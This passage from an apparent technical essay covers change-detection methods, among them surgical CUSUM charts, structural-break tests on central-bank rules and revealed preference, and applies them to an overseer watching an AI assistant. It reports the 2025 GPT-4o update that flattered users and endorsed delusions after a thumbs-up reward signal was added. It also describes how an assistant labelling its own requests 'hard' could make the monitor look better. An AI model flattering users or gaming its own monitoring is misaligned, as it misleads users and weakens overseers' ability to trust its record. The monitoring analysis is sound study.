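Detection is slow for individual surgeons because each operates on few patients. Wittenberg (2022), in *Modeling the patient mix for risk-adjusted CUSUM charts*, calculated delays for the same centre using an average run length of 7,500 patients. Detecting a doubling of the odds would take 179 patients for the surgeon with the sickest patients, or about 15 months at that surgeon's operating rate, and 267 patients for the surgeon with the healthiest, or about 21 months.

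An alarm shows only that more patients have died than the model predicted. Steiner and colleagues recommend that an independent clinician examine the deaths that led to it. The clinician may find an error by the surgeon, poor care after the operation, or a risk factor that the model omits. The Parsonnet score leaves out lung disease, for example.

### The same scores for an assistant's requests

The overseer of the customer-service assistant can treat the type of request as the risk factor. Each verdict then gets a score from the failure rates for its own group, before and after the criterion tightens:

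| Request | Failure rate before | Failure rate after | Score for a failure | Score for a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 5% | 10% | ln(0.10/0.05) = +0.693 | ln(0.90/0.95) = −0.054 |
| Hard | 30% | 35% | ln(0.35/0.30) = +0.154 | ln(0.65/0.70) = −0.074 |

A failed routine answer is strong evidence of a change because such failures used to be rare. If the criterion tightens while 80% of requests remain routine, the average score is

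0.8 × (0.10 × 0.693 − 0.90 × 0.054) + 0.2 × (0.35 × 0.154 − 0.65 × 0.074) ≈ 0.018.

This equals the divergence calculated earlier for a log that records the type of request, so the delay for an average run length of 10,000 is again about 520 cases, compared with 750 for a chart of the overall failure rate.

If the share of hard requests doubles and the criterion stays the same, the average score is −0.012, so the chart keeps returning to zero. The chart on the overall rate would raise an alarm. Adjustment also helps if a change in the case mix hides a tighter criterion:

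| Change | Overall failure rate | Delay, overall chart | Delay, adjusted chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| More hard requests | 15% | 750 cases | No alarm except by chance |
| Tighter criterion | 15% | 750 cases | 520 cases |
| Tighter criterion, and hard requests stop | 10% | No alarm except by chance | 450 cases |

### The Veterans Affairs hospitals

The US Department of Veterans Affairs runs hospitals for military veterans. Its surgical quality programme divides each hospital's observed deaths by the number expected from its patients' risks, and flags hospitals with a high ratio at the end of each quarter. Researchers compared this method with a risk-adjusted CUSUM, using the records of 697,566 patients who had non-cardiac operations at 104 hospitals between 2011 and 2016. The records cover 24 quarters at each hospital, or 2,496 hospital quarters in total.

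The quarterly ratio flagged 274 hospital quarters, or 11%. The CUSUM raised at least one alarm in 830, or 33%:

| CUSUM alarms in the quarter | Hospital quarters | Also flagged by the ratio | Not confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one | 830 | 199 | 631 (76%) |
| More than one | 311 | 117 | 194 (62%) |

The CUSUM raised its alarms a median of 49 days before the quarterly report. The earlier warning benefits patients, but the lead time mostly reflects the reporting schedule. A quarter lasts about 91 days, so alarms spread evenly across it would come a median of about 45 days before its end.

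*Comparative Effectiveness of Risk-adjusted Cumulative Sum and Periodic Evaluation* (Massarweh, Chen and colleagues, 2021), an earlier study of the same programme, used a different form of CUSUM and found that the alarm came a median of 47 days before the end of the quarter. The hospitals performed a median of 129 operations in that time.

The unconfirmed alarms are hard to interpret because the quarterly ratio does not reliably show which hospitals had become worse. It can miss a short run of deaths in an otherwise good quarter. Massarweh and colleagues found that some clusters continued after the CUSUM alarm, with as many as eight deaths that the ratio did not flag. But a median of two deaths within five days had set off the unconfirmed alarms, and two deaths can easily occur that close together by chance.

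Chance could explain a large share of the 830. The hospitals averaged about 280 operations a quarter, and a chart with an average run length of 700 operations would raise an alarm in about a third of such quarters even if no hospital's care ever changed. The median ratio of observed to expected deaths was 0.63 in quarters with no alarm, 1.28 in quarters with one and 2.49 in quarters with four or more. This suggests that the alarms carried some information, but the evidence is weaker than it looks because the ratio and the CUSUM count the same deaths, so a chance cluster of deaths raises both.

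The CUSUM also missed 75 of the 274 quarters that the ratio flagged, so an overseer who replaced the quarterly report with the chart would lose some warnings while gaining many others.

Monitoring heart surgery produced fewer alarms. Mobini, Saati and colleagues, in *Risk Adjusted Continuous Monitoring of Postoperative Mortality After Cardiac Surgery*, studied 20,927 patients at 41 Veterans Affairs hospitals between 2016 and 2020. The CUSUM flagged 3.8% of hospital quarters, and the ratio flagged 1.8%. When both flagged a hospital, the CUSUM did so a median of 17 days before the quarter ended, with 12 operations in between. When only the CUSUM flagged a hospital, the cause was again typically two deaths, this time within 22 days.

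*Evaluation of an automated safety surveillance system* applied a risk-adjusted version of Wald's test to 23,020 heart bypass admissions in Massachusetts, outside the Veterans Affairs system, and compared the results with the state's annual reports. The test raised alerts in six of 83 hospital-years, and the state reported excess deaths in five. The large surplus of alarms at the Veterans Affairs hospitals therefore depends on the thresholds and the standard of comparison, and is not an unavoidable result of monitoring case by case.

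### When the mix of patients changes

Risk adjustment stops sicker patients from pushing the chart steadily upwards, but these patients still affect how often it raises a false alarm. Each high-risk patient moves the chart further up or down than a low-risk patient does, so it reaches the threshold by chance after fewer patients. Wittenberg calculated the effect for more than 100,000 possible patient mixes and found that the number of false alarms nearly doubled in some cases.

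Real changes in the mix at the British centre were much smaller. The table shows Wittenberg's results for a chart with an average run length of 7,500 patients under the mix of 1992–1993:

| Patients | Average Parsonnet score | Average run length |
|---|---|---|
| Centre, 1992–1993 | 8.9 | 7,500 |
| Centre, single years 1994–1998 | 8.3–10.7 | 6,713–7,974 |
| Surgeon with the sickest patients | 12.5 | 6,063 |
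| Surgeon with the healthiest patients | 4.3 | 10,759 |
| Artificial high-risk mix | 19.4 | 4,342 |

A threshold set for the whole centre stayed roughly right for the centre over five years but was wrong for some surgeons. The method used to calculate the average run length can matter as much as the patients. Wittenberg's more precise method gives about 7,400 patients for Steiner and colleagues' first chart, not 9,600.

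Wittenberg also simulated a chart that raises a false alarm 149 patients after a switch to the high-risk mix, but with an average run length of 4,342, a false alarm comes that soon only about 3% of the time. In another simulation, the odds of death doubled just as the patients became healthier, and the chart missed the change.

One remedy is to recalculate the threshold for every patient. Woodall, Fogel and Steiner (2015), in *The Monitoring and Improvement of Surgical-Outcome Quality*, describe a method by Zhang and Woodall that does this by simulation, using the risk scores of the patients who have arrived. It needs a lot of computation but avoids having to guess the future patient mix. Wittenberg recommends either this method or a second monitor on the patient mix.

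A company with plenty of verdicts can simply set a high threshold. Lorden's argument about false alarms holds for any mix of cases, provided that the predicted failure rates are right, so a threshold of ln(10,000), or 9.21, guarantees an average run length of at least 10,000 however the requests change. Hospitals cannot use such a high threshold because they would wait too long for an alarm. At the threshold of 4.5 that Steiner and colleagues chose, the guaranteed minimum is only 90 patients, so they had to calculate the run length for a particular mix.

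### Early false alarms

A chart with an average run length of several thousand patients can still raise a false alarm much sooner. Gombay, Hussein and Steiner (2011), in *Monitoring binary outcomes using risk-adjusted charts*, simulated the heart surgery chart 5,000 times with no change in performance. The average time to a false alarm was 6,967 patients, but half of the runs had a false alarm by patient 4,824 and a quarter by patient 2,063. A few long runs, the longest of 53,280 patients, raise the average. At 1,000 operations a year, the centre would have about a 13% chance of a false alarm in the first year.

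When Gombay and colleagues simulated a doubling of the odds of death after 9,000 patients, the CUSUM had already raised a false alarm in 70% of runs. They therefore tested four alternatives that limit the chance of any false alarm to about 5% over 9,600 patients. These were slower to detect a change. When the odds doubled after 3,000 patients, the alternatives took between about 950 and 1,080 patients to raise an alarm, compared with about 180 for the CUSUM in runs where it had not already raised a false alarm.

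For a hospital, the CUSUM's early alarms are usually a smaller problem than a delay in detection. If the odds of death really have doubled, about five more patients in every 100 die, so waiting for another 770 patients would mean roughly 40 extra deaths. Early alarms become a bigger problem if nobody has time to investigate them and staff learn to ignore the chart.

### Risk models that go out of date

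A risk-adjusted chart measures performance against a prediction, which can become wrong. Victor Parsonnet's team developed a risk score for heart surgery in New Jersey in 1989. Poloniecki, Valencia and Littlejohns (1998), in *Cumulative risk adjusted mortality chart for detecting changes in death rate*, applied the score to 3,983 heart operations at St George's Hospital in London between 1992 and 1995. The score predicted 376 deaths, but 277 patients died, 26% fewer than predicted.

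A risk model that overestimates deaths makes a chart slow to detect a decline in surgical performance. If the death rate at St George's had doubled, it would have been only 47% above the model's prediction. Woodall and colleagues warn that risk models tend to overestimate deaths as surgery improves, and recommend updating them regularly. Steiner and colleagues reduced the problem by refitting the Parsonnet score to their own centre's results. Staff can also use the team's second chart, which looks for improvement, to decide when to estimate the risks again.

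Updating the baseline too readily can also make a decline harder to detect. Poloniecki and colleagues compared the most recent operations, a group large enough that 16 deaths were expected, with all earlier ones. Steiner and colleagues point out that this baseline shifts as results come in, so it can absorb a small, gradual decline.

Adjusting for the date raises the same difficulty. Cordier, Le Thien and colleagues (2024), in *A time-adjusted control chart for monitoring surgical outcome variations*, studied 151,588 patients who had bowel surgery at 148 French hospitals. The death rate was highest between July and September, at 4.2%, compared with 3.9% for the whole year. The researchers made one set of charts adjusted only for patients' characteristics and another also adjusted for year and season. Of the 59 signals from the two sets, 19 appeared in only one set.

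Cordier and colleagues treat the date-adjusted charts as the better standard, but they had no independent record of which signals were real. The adjustment removes national trends, which is right if a trend reflects sicker patients or changes in how hospitals record diagnoses, but a trend may also reflect worse care everywhere, which the adjustment would hide. Similarly, a company that compares its assistant with the average of many assistants could miss a change in criterion that affects them all.

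### A criterion that stayed the same

In all these studies of deaths, the criterion of success stayed the same. A patient who died within 30 days counted as a failure in both 1992 and 1998. When the risk model was good, the charts did well at separating changes in performance from changes in the patients, but the studies did not test whether a monitor can detect a new goal.

If a hospital began to count deaths within 90 days, more operations would count as failures, and the chart could raise an alarm even though the surgeons worked exactly as before. The alarm would look the same as one caused by worse surgery. The assistant's adjusted chart has the same weakness, so the overseer still needs graders to judge old answers again.

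The scoring method transfers easily, most directly to clinical AI models that predict outcomes such as death. For an open-ended assistant, the risk model is difficult to build. Surgeons have an agreed list of risk factors, but a company has to decide for itself which features make a request hard. It also has to fit the model to past verdicts, so the predictions will be out of date as soon as the criterion changes.

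The assistant should not classify the requests it receives. Steiner and colleagues warn that if a risk score includes matters of judgement, surgeons can overstate their patients' risks, knowingly or not, and always appear to do better than predicted. An assistant that labelled too many conversations "hard" would benefit in the same way.

Handing over a case partway through causes a related bias. At the British centre, a senior surgeon took over when a trainee's operation ran into serious trouble, and any death then counted against the senior surgeon. Likewise, a company that judges its AI assistant only on the conversations the assistant finishes will miss the ones the assistant passed to staff.

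The greatest practical difference between the heart centre and the assistant is the amount of data. The centre took a year to perform 1,000 operations, while graders can judge 1,000 of the assistant's answers in a day. An average run length of 10,000 cases therefore means a false alarm about every ten years at the centre but every ten days for the assistant. To have only one false alarm a year, the company would need an average run length of 365,000. By the delay formula, detecting the tighter criterion would then take about 720 verdicts instead of 520, which is still less than a day's work for the graders.

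## Econometric tests on changes of objective

Governments have several times changed the goals they set for their central banks, and economists have tested whether the banks then behaved differently. Most of these tests are for a structural break, which is a change in the coefficients of a relation at some date.

### A break at a known date

For the customer-service assistant, the relation could link the weekly failure rate to h, the share of hard requests. At the original rejection rates of 5% for routine answers and 30% for hard ones, the relation is a straight line:

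failure rate = 5% + 25% × h.

As the share of hard requests, h, rises, the assistant moves along this line. The tighter criterion, with rates of 10% on easy requests and 35% on hard ones, changes the line to 10% + 25% × h.

Gregory Chow's test, from 1960, applies when the overseer knows the date of the possible break. It fits one line to all the weeks, then separate lines to the weeks before and after the date. Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so the test asks whether the improvement is larger than chance would produce. With n weeks and k coefficients per line, the statistic is

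F = [(S − S₁ − S₂) / k] / [(S₁ + S₂) / (n − 2k)],

where S is the sum of squared errors around the single line, and S₁ and S₂ are the sums around the separate lines. Suppose there are 104 weeks, S is 260, and S₁ and S₂ add up to 200. Then F = (60/2) / (200/100) = 15. Chance alone would push F above 3.1 only 5% of the time, so the overseer can conclude that the line has moved.

### A break at an unknown date

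An overseer who picks the date after looking at the data cannot use that threshold, because the largest F statistic among many dates will often exceed it by chance. Donald Andrews worked out the correct threshold in 1993. His test calculates F for every date, usually excluding the first and last 15% of the sample, and uses the largest value. For a line with two coefficients, that value must exceed about 5.9 instead of 3.1.

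In 1998, Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron extended the method to several breaks. One version of their procedure finds the date that best splits the sample in two, then tests each part for a further break, and continues until it finds no more. It also gives a confidence interval for each break date.

These tests are designed more for studying past changes than for detecting new ones as they happen. In *Multivariate methods for monitoring structural change*, Groen, Kapetanios and Price (2009) studied British inflation from 1992 to August 2007 and wanted to examine a possible break in October 2005. Leaving out the last 15% of the data would have removed about 28 months, including that date.

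Breaks near the end of a sample are hard to find even when a test covers those dates. Otto and Breitung (2020), in *Backward CUSUM for Testing and Monitoring Structural Change*, simulated series of 200 observations whose mean shifted by 0.8 standard deviations. They compared Andrews's test with a CUSUM test that Brown, Durbin and Evans proposed in 1975. Unlike the factory chart of the same name, that CUSUM test adds up the errors of one-step forecasts from the start of the sample and never resets to zero. Otto and Breitung's own test adds up the same errors backwards from the latest observation.

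| Share of the sample before the break | Andrews's test | 1975 CUSUM test | Backward CUSUM test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 52% | 74% | 54% |
| 40% | 100% | 92% | 100% |
| 60% | 100% | 73% | 100% |
| 90% | 47% | 6% | 56% |

The table shows the percentage of breaks that each test detected. The 1975 test detected the latest break at a rate barely above its false alarm rate of about 4%. By the time of that break, it had already added up 180 forecast errors that contained only noise, and the 20 informative ones changed the total little.

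### Monitoring as the data arrive

*Monitoring Structural Change* (Chu, White and Stinchcombe, 1996) proposed two monitors that remain valid when checked after every new observation. Both start from a reference period in which the coefficients were stable. The fluctuation monitor keeps re-estimating the coefficients and raises an alarm if they move too far from their reference values. The CUSUM monitor adds up forecast errors from the start of monitoring and raises an alarm if the total, positive or negative, crosses a limit that widens over time.

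With a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm, Otto and Breitung's version of that limit, in standard deviations of the forecast error, is

√(t × [ln(t/m) + 5.99]),

where m is the number of observations in the reference period and t is the number since that period began. If m is 200, the limit is about 35 when monitoring starts, 52 after 200 new observations and 97 after 1,000.

Chu and colleagues found in simulations that both monitors controlled the false alarm rate in large samples. The detection delay depended on the size and date of the break and the amount of noise. Otto and Breitung later tested the CUSUM monitor with a reference period of 200 observations and a shift of 0.8 standard deviations. The monitor raised a false alarm in 2.2% of runs, less than half the permitted 5%, probably because the 5% limit covers monitoring that never ends, while the simulations stopped at 4,000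 observations.

| New observations before the break | Limit at that point | Average delay, monitor of Chu and colleagues | Average delay, backward monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 44 | 70 | 28 |
| 200 | 52 | 80 | 34 |
| 600 | 77 | 112 | 57 |
| 1,000 | 97 | 137 | 81 |

The widening limit explains most of the extra delay for late breaks. Each observation after the break adds at most 0.8 to the total on average, so the monitor needs at least 55 observations to reach a limit of 44 and at least 121 to reach 97. The actual delay is somewhat longer because the forecasts adapt to the new mean, which makes the later errors smaller. Random errors from before the break can also lengthen the delay by leaving the total with the opposite sign from the shift.

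The backward monitor is faster because it checks every possible starting date and can ignore the uneventful period. In data on daily US coronavirus infections in 2020, it detected the second and third waves 2 to 16 days earlier than the older monitor. *Sequential monitoring for distributional changepoints using degenerate U-statistics* (2025) likewise proves that monitors built like Page's CUSUM detect late changes with shorter delays.

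A late break also leaves less time for detection if monitoring has a fixed end. In simulations by Groen and colleagues with 100 reference observations and 100 new ones, a monitor on a single series detected about 72% of breaks that came after 25 new observations, 63% of those after 50, and 36% of those after 75. The shifts averaged one standard deviation. Monitoring 20 series at once, four of which broke together, raised the rates to 98%, 91% and 54%. An overseer could monitor several measures of an assistant's quality together if a new policy is likely to affect them at the same time.

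The CUSUM monitor of Chu and colleagues also cannot detect a change of objective that leaves the average outcome the same, because it adds up positive and negative forecast errors. Suppose a central bank starts to react twice as strongly to inflation, and inflation is above its target as often as below it. Interest rates will be higher than forecast in some months and lower in others, and the errors will cancel out. Otto and Breitung's monitor multiplies each error by the inputs before adding it up. In this example, positive errors coincide with high inflation and negative errors with low inflation, so the products all have the same sign and accumulate.

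### The Taylor rule

A central bank's main decision is the short-term interest rate. In 1993 the economist John Taylor described this decision with a simple equation:

r = β₁ + β₂π + β₃y,

where r is the interest rate, π is inflation and y is the output gap, the percentage by which the economy's output exceeds its sustainable level. Taylor's own version, for an inflation target of 2%, was r = 1 + 1.5π + 0.5y. If inflation is 4% and the output gap is zero, the rule gives an interest rate of 7%. If inflation rises by another point, the rate rises by 1.5 points.

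Inflation and the output gap are the inputs, and the interest rate is the bank's output. Higher interest rates in a year of high inflation are a response to the inputs, but a change in β₂ or β₃ means that the bank now responds differently to the same inputs. Economists have to infer the bank's objective from this behaviour, whereas the verdicts that graders give an assistant show what counts as success.

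A new inflation target affects the rule through its intercept, β₁ = r* + (1 − β₂)π*, where π* is the target and r* is the inflation-adjusted interest rate that keeps the economy in balance. With r* = 2 and β₂ = 1.5, raising the target from 2% to 3% lowers β₁ from 1 to 0.5. A fall in r* from 2 to 1.5 has the same effect, although it is a change in the economy and not in the target. If β₂ is 1, the target drops out of the equation, so no amount of data on interest rates, inflation and output would reveal a new one.

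### Inflation targeting in three countries

In the early 1990s several governments and central banks adopted inflation targeting, in which the bank publicly commits to a numerical target for inflation. Many economists expected these banks to react more strongly to inflation as a result. Creel and Hubert (2010), in *Has Inflation Targeting Changed Monetary Policy Preferences?*, tested this expectation for Canada, Sweden and the United Kingdom with monthly data from 1987 to 2007. They chose this period to exclude the general fight against high inflation in the early 1980s.

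They first searched for structural breaks at unknown dates. The table gives the most important break in each country and the long-run response to expected inflation, β₂, before and after it, with standard errors in parentheses.

| Country | Targeting adopted | Estimated break | β₂ before | β₂ after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | February 1991, fully in place by the end of 1995 | October 1995 | 0.49 (1.60) | −1.63 (1.17) |
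| Sweden | January 1993, fully in place in January 1995 | October 1992 | 0.75 (0.25) | 1.13 (0.60) |
| United Kingdom | October 1992 | December 1992 | 1.52 (0.85) | 1.07 (0.95) |

The breaks came close to the adoption or completion of inflation targeting, but β₂ did not clearly rise, so someone relying on the dates alone could wrongly conclude that the banks' priorities had changed. The test reacts to changes in the size of the errors as well as in the coefficients, so a bank becoming more predictable is enough to produce a break. All three banks did become more predictable, with errors shrinking sharply. In the United Kingdom, the standard deviation of the errors fell from 0.46 to 0.15 percentage points.

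The second method lets the coefficients drift a little every month. The response to inflation declined in Canada and Sweden, and was stable and never clearly different from zero in the United Kingdom. The third method assumes that the bank switches between two sets of coefficients and estimates which set applied at each date. Canada had the same set before and after the transition to inflation targeting. Sweden switched to a set with a weaker response to inflation (from 2.43 to 0.21), and the United Kingdom gradually made a similar switch (from 1.14 to −0.14).

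Creel and Hubert conclude that inflation targeting did not lead to a stronger response to inflation. Three different methods agree on this, but the first provides much weaker evidence than the other two. If the estimates before and after the break are independent, the 95% confidence interval for the change in the British coefficient runs from about −3 to +2, so an increase as large as Taylor's original coefficient would fit the data.

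The break method's result also depends on which inflation figure the bank is assumed to watch. The table uses inflation nine months ahead. With current inflation instead, the estimated response rises from −0.24 to 1.67 in Canada and from 0.36 to 1.63 in Sweden. Neither increase is statistically clear, but both are in the direction that Creel and Hubert rejected. They acknowledge that these estimates are unstable, which is one reason they turned to the other methods.

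### British break dates and announcements

De Lipsis (2021), in *Dating Structural Changes in UK Monetary Policy*, estimated when Britain's monetary policy rule changed between 1972 and 2016 and compared the dates with a list of announced reforms. Changes in the behaviour of inflation and output can be mistaken for a change in the rule, so he first tested these two inputs and found breaks in 1980 and 2008. He then searched for breaks in the rule within the periods between those dates, and finally tested whether the rule had also changed at the dates themselves. The evidence of a rule change was clear for 2008 but fell short of his 1% standard for 1980, so he treated the 1980 break as a change in the economy only.

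He found six changes in the rule, after the third quarter of 1978, the second quarters of 1988, 1991, 2001 and 2008, and the third quarter of 2011. The confidence intervals were narrow and did not overlap. Several of the best-known reforms have no matching change:

| Announced change | Date | Nearest estimated change in the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Entry into the European Exchange Rate Mechanism, which linked the pound to other currencies | October 1990 | Mid-1991, three quarters later |
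| Inflation targeting | October 1992 | Mid-1991, five quarters earlier |
| Independence of the Bank of England in setting interest rates | May 1997 | None within four years |
| New price index and number for the inflation target | December 2003 | None within two years |
| Start of large-scale bond purchases | March 2009 | Mid-2008, two quarters earlier |
| Second round of bond purchases | October 2011 | The same quarter |

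A rule with constant coefficients explained 36% of the variation in interest rates, and allowing for the six breaks explained another 61%. The constant rule even implied that the bank lowered interest rates when the economy was running above its sustainable level. Some of the improvement is automatic, since the breaks add 18 coefficients to a model fitted to fewer than 180 quarters of data. One of the seven periods contains only 13 quarters. De Lipsis warns that his tests rely on large-sample approximations, so they could both detect false breaks and miss real ones.

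Tests that assume the dates of changes in advance can reach different conclusions from tests that estimate them. De Lipsis contrasts his results with those of Adam, Cobham and Girardin, who in 2005 split the data at announced reforms and found a major change in 1997. He estimated the dates from the data and found no such change.

### The 2003 change of target

Until December 2003, the British government asked the Bank of England to keep inflation at 2.5% as measured by RPIX, an index of retail prices that excludes mortgage interest. The government then replaced this with a target of 2% for the consumer prices index (CPI). The CPI is calculated differently and usually shows lower inflation, and Creel and Hubert note that economists generally regard the two targets as equivalent. An overseer who read only the announcement might still conclude that the bank now had to be stricter.

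Groen and colleagues ran their monitor on 77 components of British retail prices from September 2001, and it raised an alarm in December 2003, the month the inflation target changed. They doubt that the new target caused the alarm, because an effect on prices would be unlikely to appear in the same month. The date also depended on hindsight, because they had modelled each price's normal behaviour on data from the whole period. When they used only data from before monitoring began, the alarm came in October 2005, after a steep rise in energy prices. Average RPIX inflation was 0.16 percentage points higher after December 2003 than before, with a standard error of 0.30. This difference is consistent with an unchanged goal but does not rule out a shift of half a point.

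### Why an announcement may have no matching break

For 2003, the best explanation is that the bank changed only its stated goal, not the goal it worked toward in practice. The two targets were meant to be about equally demanding, so the bank had no reason to set interest rates differently. If so, finding no break is the correct result, and an alarm in response to the announcement would have been false.

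The test's lack of power probably matters too. If the government really had lowered the target by half a point, the intercept of the Taylor rule would have risen by only 0.25 points, given β₂ = 1.5. De Lipsis would have had to detect that shift in 28 quarters of data, during which the bank also responded to events that the rule leaves out. His null result for 2003 therefore adds little to the evidence from the arithmetic of the two indices.

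By contrast, there was a large change in behaviour near the introduction of inflation targeting in 1992. De Lipsis places the change in 1991 with 95% confidence, more than a year before the announcement. Creel and Hubert estimate December 1992, but their 90% interval runs from December 1990 to January 1993, so both studies may have found the same break. De Lipsis suggests that the bank had already changed its conduct by the time the government gave it a formal target. Inflation was falling from 1991, and he regards the reforms of 1992 and 1997 as parts of a change that had started earlier.

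The evidence does not settle whether the Bank of England's working goal changed in 1997. Until then, its inflation target had been 2.5% "or less". Independence came with a symmetric target, under which inflation below 2.5% also counted as a miss. This changed the objective on paper, but it would affect interest rates mainly when inflation was too low, and a rule with a single β₂ treats high and low inflation alike. The bank may have kept its old working goal, or it may have changed its conduct in a way the test was poorly suited to detect.

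These cases show why announcements are an imperfect check on a detector. If an overseer counts every announcement as a real change, a detector will seem to miss announced changes that never affected behaviour, and to raise false alarms when behaviour changed before the announcement.

### A changed rule in a changed economy

A central bank can also change its rule while its objective stays the same. Suppose inflation is s points above target and the bank raises the interest rate by x points. Each point lowers inflation by b points, but higher rates also harm the economy, and the bank gives that harm a weight of λ. It chooses x to minimize

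(s − bx)² + λx²,

which gives x = s × b/(b² + λ). The objective is λ, while b describes the economy. The response to each point of excess inflation depends on both:

| | b | λ | Rise in the interest rate per point of excess inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original situation | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.0 |
| Interest rates become more effective | 1.0 | 0.25 | 0.8 |
| The bank cares more about the harm | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.8 |

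Someone who sees only inflation and interest rates would find the same break in the last two rows. De Lipsis says that the breaks he finds could reflect either new preferences or the best response to a changed economy, and that telling the two apart would require a separate model of the economy.

The same problem arises in interpreting inflation targeting. Creel and Hubert suggest that a credible target may have kept the public's expectations of inflation stable, so the bank no longer needed to react as strongly. A weaker response to inflation would then be a sign that the commitment worked, not that the bank cared less about inflation.

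### Choices that no fixed tastes can explain

Economists can test more directly whether a consumer's objective has changed, because they can observe which alternatives the consumer could afford. Paul Samuelson introduced the method, called revealed preference, in the 1930s. If someone buys one basket of goods when they could afford another, they reveal that they like the first at least as much. If the other basket was cheaper, they must like the first more, since they could have bought the other and had money left over.

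Take a person who buys only tobacco and food:

| | Price of tobacco | Price of food | Units bought (tobacco, food) | Cost | Cost of the other year's basket |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | £2 | £1 | 6, 4 | £16 | £14 |
| Year 2 | £1 | £1 | 3, 8 | £11 | £10 |

In year 1 this person could have bought the second basket for £14 but spent £16 on the first, so they preferred the first. In year 2 they could have bought the first basket for £10 but spent £11 on the second, so they preferred the second. No fixed tastes can produce both choices. Changes in prices or budget cannot explain the contradiction, because the comparison already allows for them.

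Smoking in Britain declined as tobacco prices rose and people became more aware of the health risks. The decline alone does not show that tastes changed, because rising prices could explain it even if tastes were fixed. *Prices versus preferences* (Adams, Blundell and colleagues, 2015) develops a method to separate the effect of prices from that of changing tastes.

They assume that a consumer's satisfaction has a fixed part, which depends on all the goods, and a part that depends only on tobacco and can change over time:

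satisfaction = v(q) + αₜ × (quantity of tobacco),

where q is the whole basket and αₜ measures the taste for tobacco in year t. A fall in α has the same effect on purchases as a tax. The consumer behaves as if tastes had stayed the same and the price had risen to a "virtual price" of p − αₜ/λₜ, where λₜ is the value the consumer places on an extra pound.

In the example, let α be zero in year 1 and let the taste change in year 2 be equivalent to a tax of τ pounds per unit of tobacco. At virtual prices, the first basket then costs 10 + 6τ and the second costs 11 + 3τ. The contradiction disappears if the first basket costs more than the second, which requires 10 + 6τ > 11 + 3τ, or τ > 1/3. The person's taste for tobacco must therefore have fallen by the equivalent of a tax of more than 33 pence per unit.

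Adams and colleagues prove that changes in the taste for a single good can explain any series of purchases in which the quantity of that good differs every time. Their method therefore cannot reject the assumption that only the taste for tobacco changed. It calculates the smallest taste changes that would explain the data, so it is more likely to understate a change than to overstate it. If prices and budgets can explain all the purchases, the estimated change is zero, even if tastes did change.

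They applied the method to British household spending since 1980. The survey questioned different households each time, so they followed groups of people born in the same period and compared heavy smokers with heavy smokers and light smokers with light ones. This assumes that taste changes did not alter the order of people from lightest to heaviest smoker at given prices and budgets. Their main result is that the tastes of better-educated groups shifted further away from tobacco than those of less-educated groups, and the differences in willingness to pay for it were statistically significant.

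A change in taste in this sense need not be a change in what people ultimately want. Someone who has always wanted a long life may give up smoking after learning that it causes cancer. Their choices would show a falling taste for tobacco, although only their knowledge has changed. Adams and colleagues treat the effect of information campaigns as a change in taste to compare such campaigns with taxes.

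Revealed preference is also a weak test when budgets hardly cross, meaning that one year's budget allows nearly everything the other does and more. Suppose the person in the example instead has twice as much to spend in year 2 and buys 6 units of tobacco and 16 of food for £22. At year 1 prices, this basket would have cost £28, more than the £16 they spent. We therefore can't tell from their year 1 choice how they would have compared the two baskets, and no contradiction is possible. The ratio of tobacco to food has fallen as much as before, but the test would find no change in taste. Steadily rising incomes can hide changes in taste for years in this way.

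A website that infers readers' interests from their clicks has the same weakness. Suppose a reader of real-estate news chose articles on dwelling houses over articles on holiday homes in March and did the opposite in June. If the site displayed both kinds each time, this one reversal is only weak evidence of a new interest, because people also click at random. If the site displayed only dwelling houses in March and only holiday homes in June, the clicks could have come from a reader whose interests never changed. To allow the comparison, the site can record which articles it displayed and occasionally offer an old choice again.

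## Deployed AI systems whose objective changed

A company that runs an AI system can track the system's objective more easily than economists can infer a central bank's goal from its decisions, because the company sets the training rewards and writes the grading instructions. Developers have still missed the effects of changes they made, and outsiders have struggled to show that a company made any change.

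### A flattering update to ChatGPT

OpenAI trains the models behind ChatGPT partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes replies, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. An April 2025 update to GPT-4o added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), this and other changes probably weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

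The training reward had moved away from the company's standard for a good reply, which had not changed. The company's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy. The reward was a proxy for that standard and no longer matched it. A thumbs-up shows that a user liked a reply, but people sometimes like agreement more than good advice. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

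OpenAI checked the update in several ways before the launch:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Tests on fixed sets of prompts | Generally good, but none of the tests used to approve a launch tracked sycophancy |
| Trial with a small number of users | The users seemed to like the new model |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but sycophancy was not an explicit part of the testing |

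OpenAI launched the update because the user trial was positive, and later called this the wrong decision. The trial was a weak check because its measures included the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that were now used as a reward signal in training, so a model that had learned to win approval should do well on it.

OpenAI began releasing the update to ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users, on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, early usage and user feedback had made it clear that something was wrong. Staff changed the model's system prompt late that night and on Monday began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. Users had complained widely, and VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) reports that some replies supported delusions. OpenAI took about three days from the start of the release to detect the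 problem and about five to finish reversing it.

OpenAI needed a different measurement, because the thumbs ratings looked good and detecting changes in them sooner would not have helped. Graders could have checked replies from the old and new models against the Model Spec before launch. If the share of sycophantic replies had risen from 10% to 20%, about 200 replies from each model would have given an 80% chance of detecting the increase. OpenAI has since started to add tests for sycophancy to its launch process.

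### Goblins in the GPT-5 models

OpenAI took much longer to trace a fault that appeared after it launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025. ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%, according to The Deep Feed (2026). The cause was a reward signal for an optional "Nerdy" personality, which unintentionally gave higher scores to replies with metaphors about such creatures.

Users and staff noticed a larger increase with GPT-5.4. OpenAI split the traffic by personality and found that "Nerdy" accounted for 2.5% of the traffic but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins, a rate about 78 times that of the rest of the traffic. An overall count would have shown the increase but not where it was concentrated.

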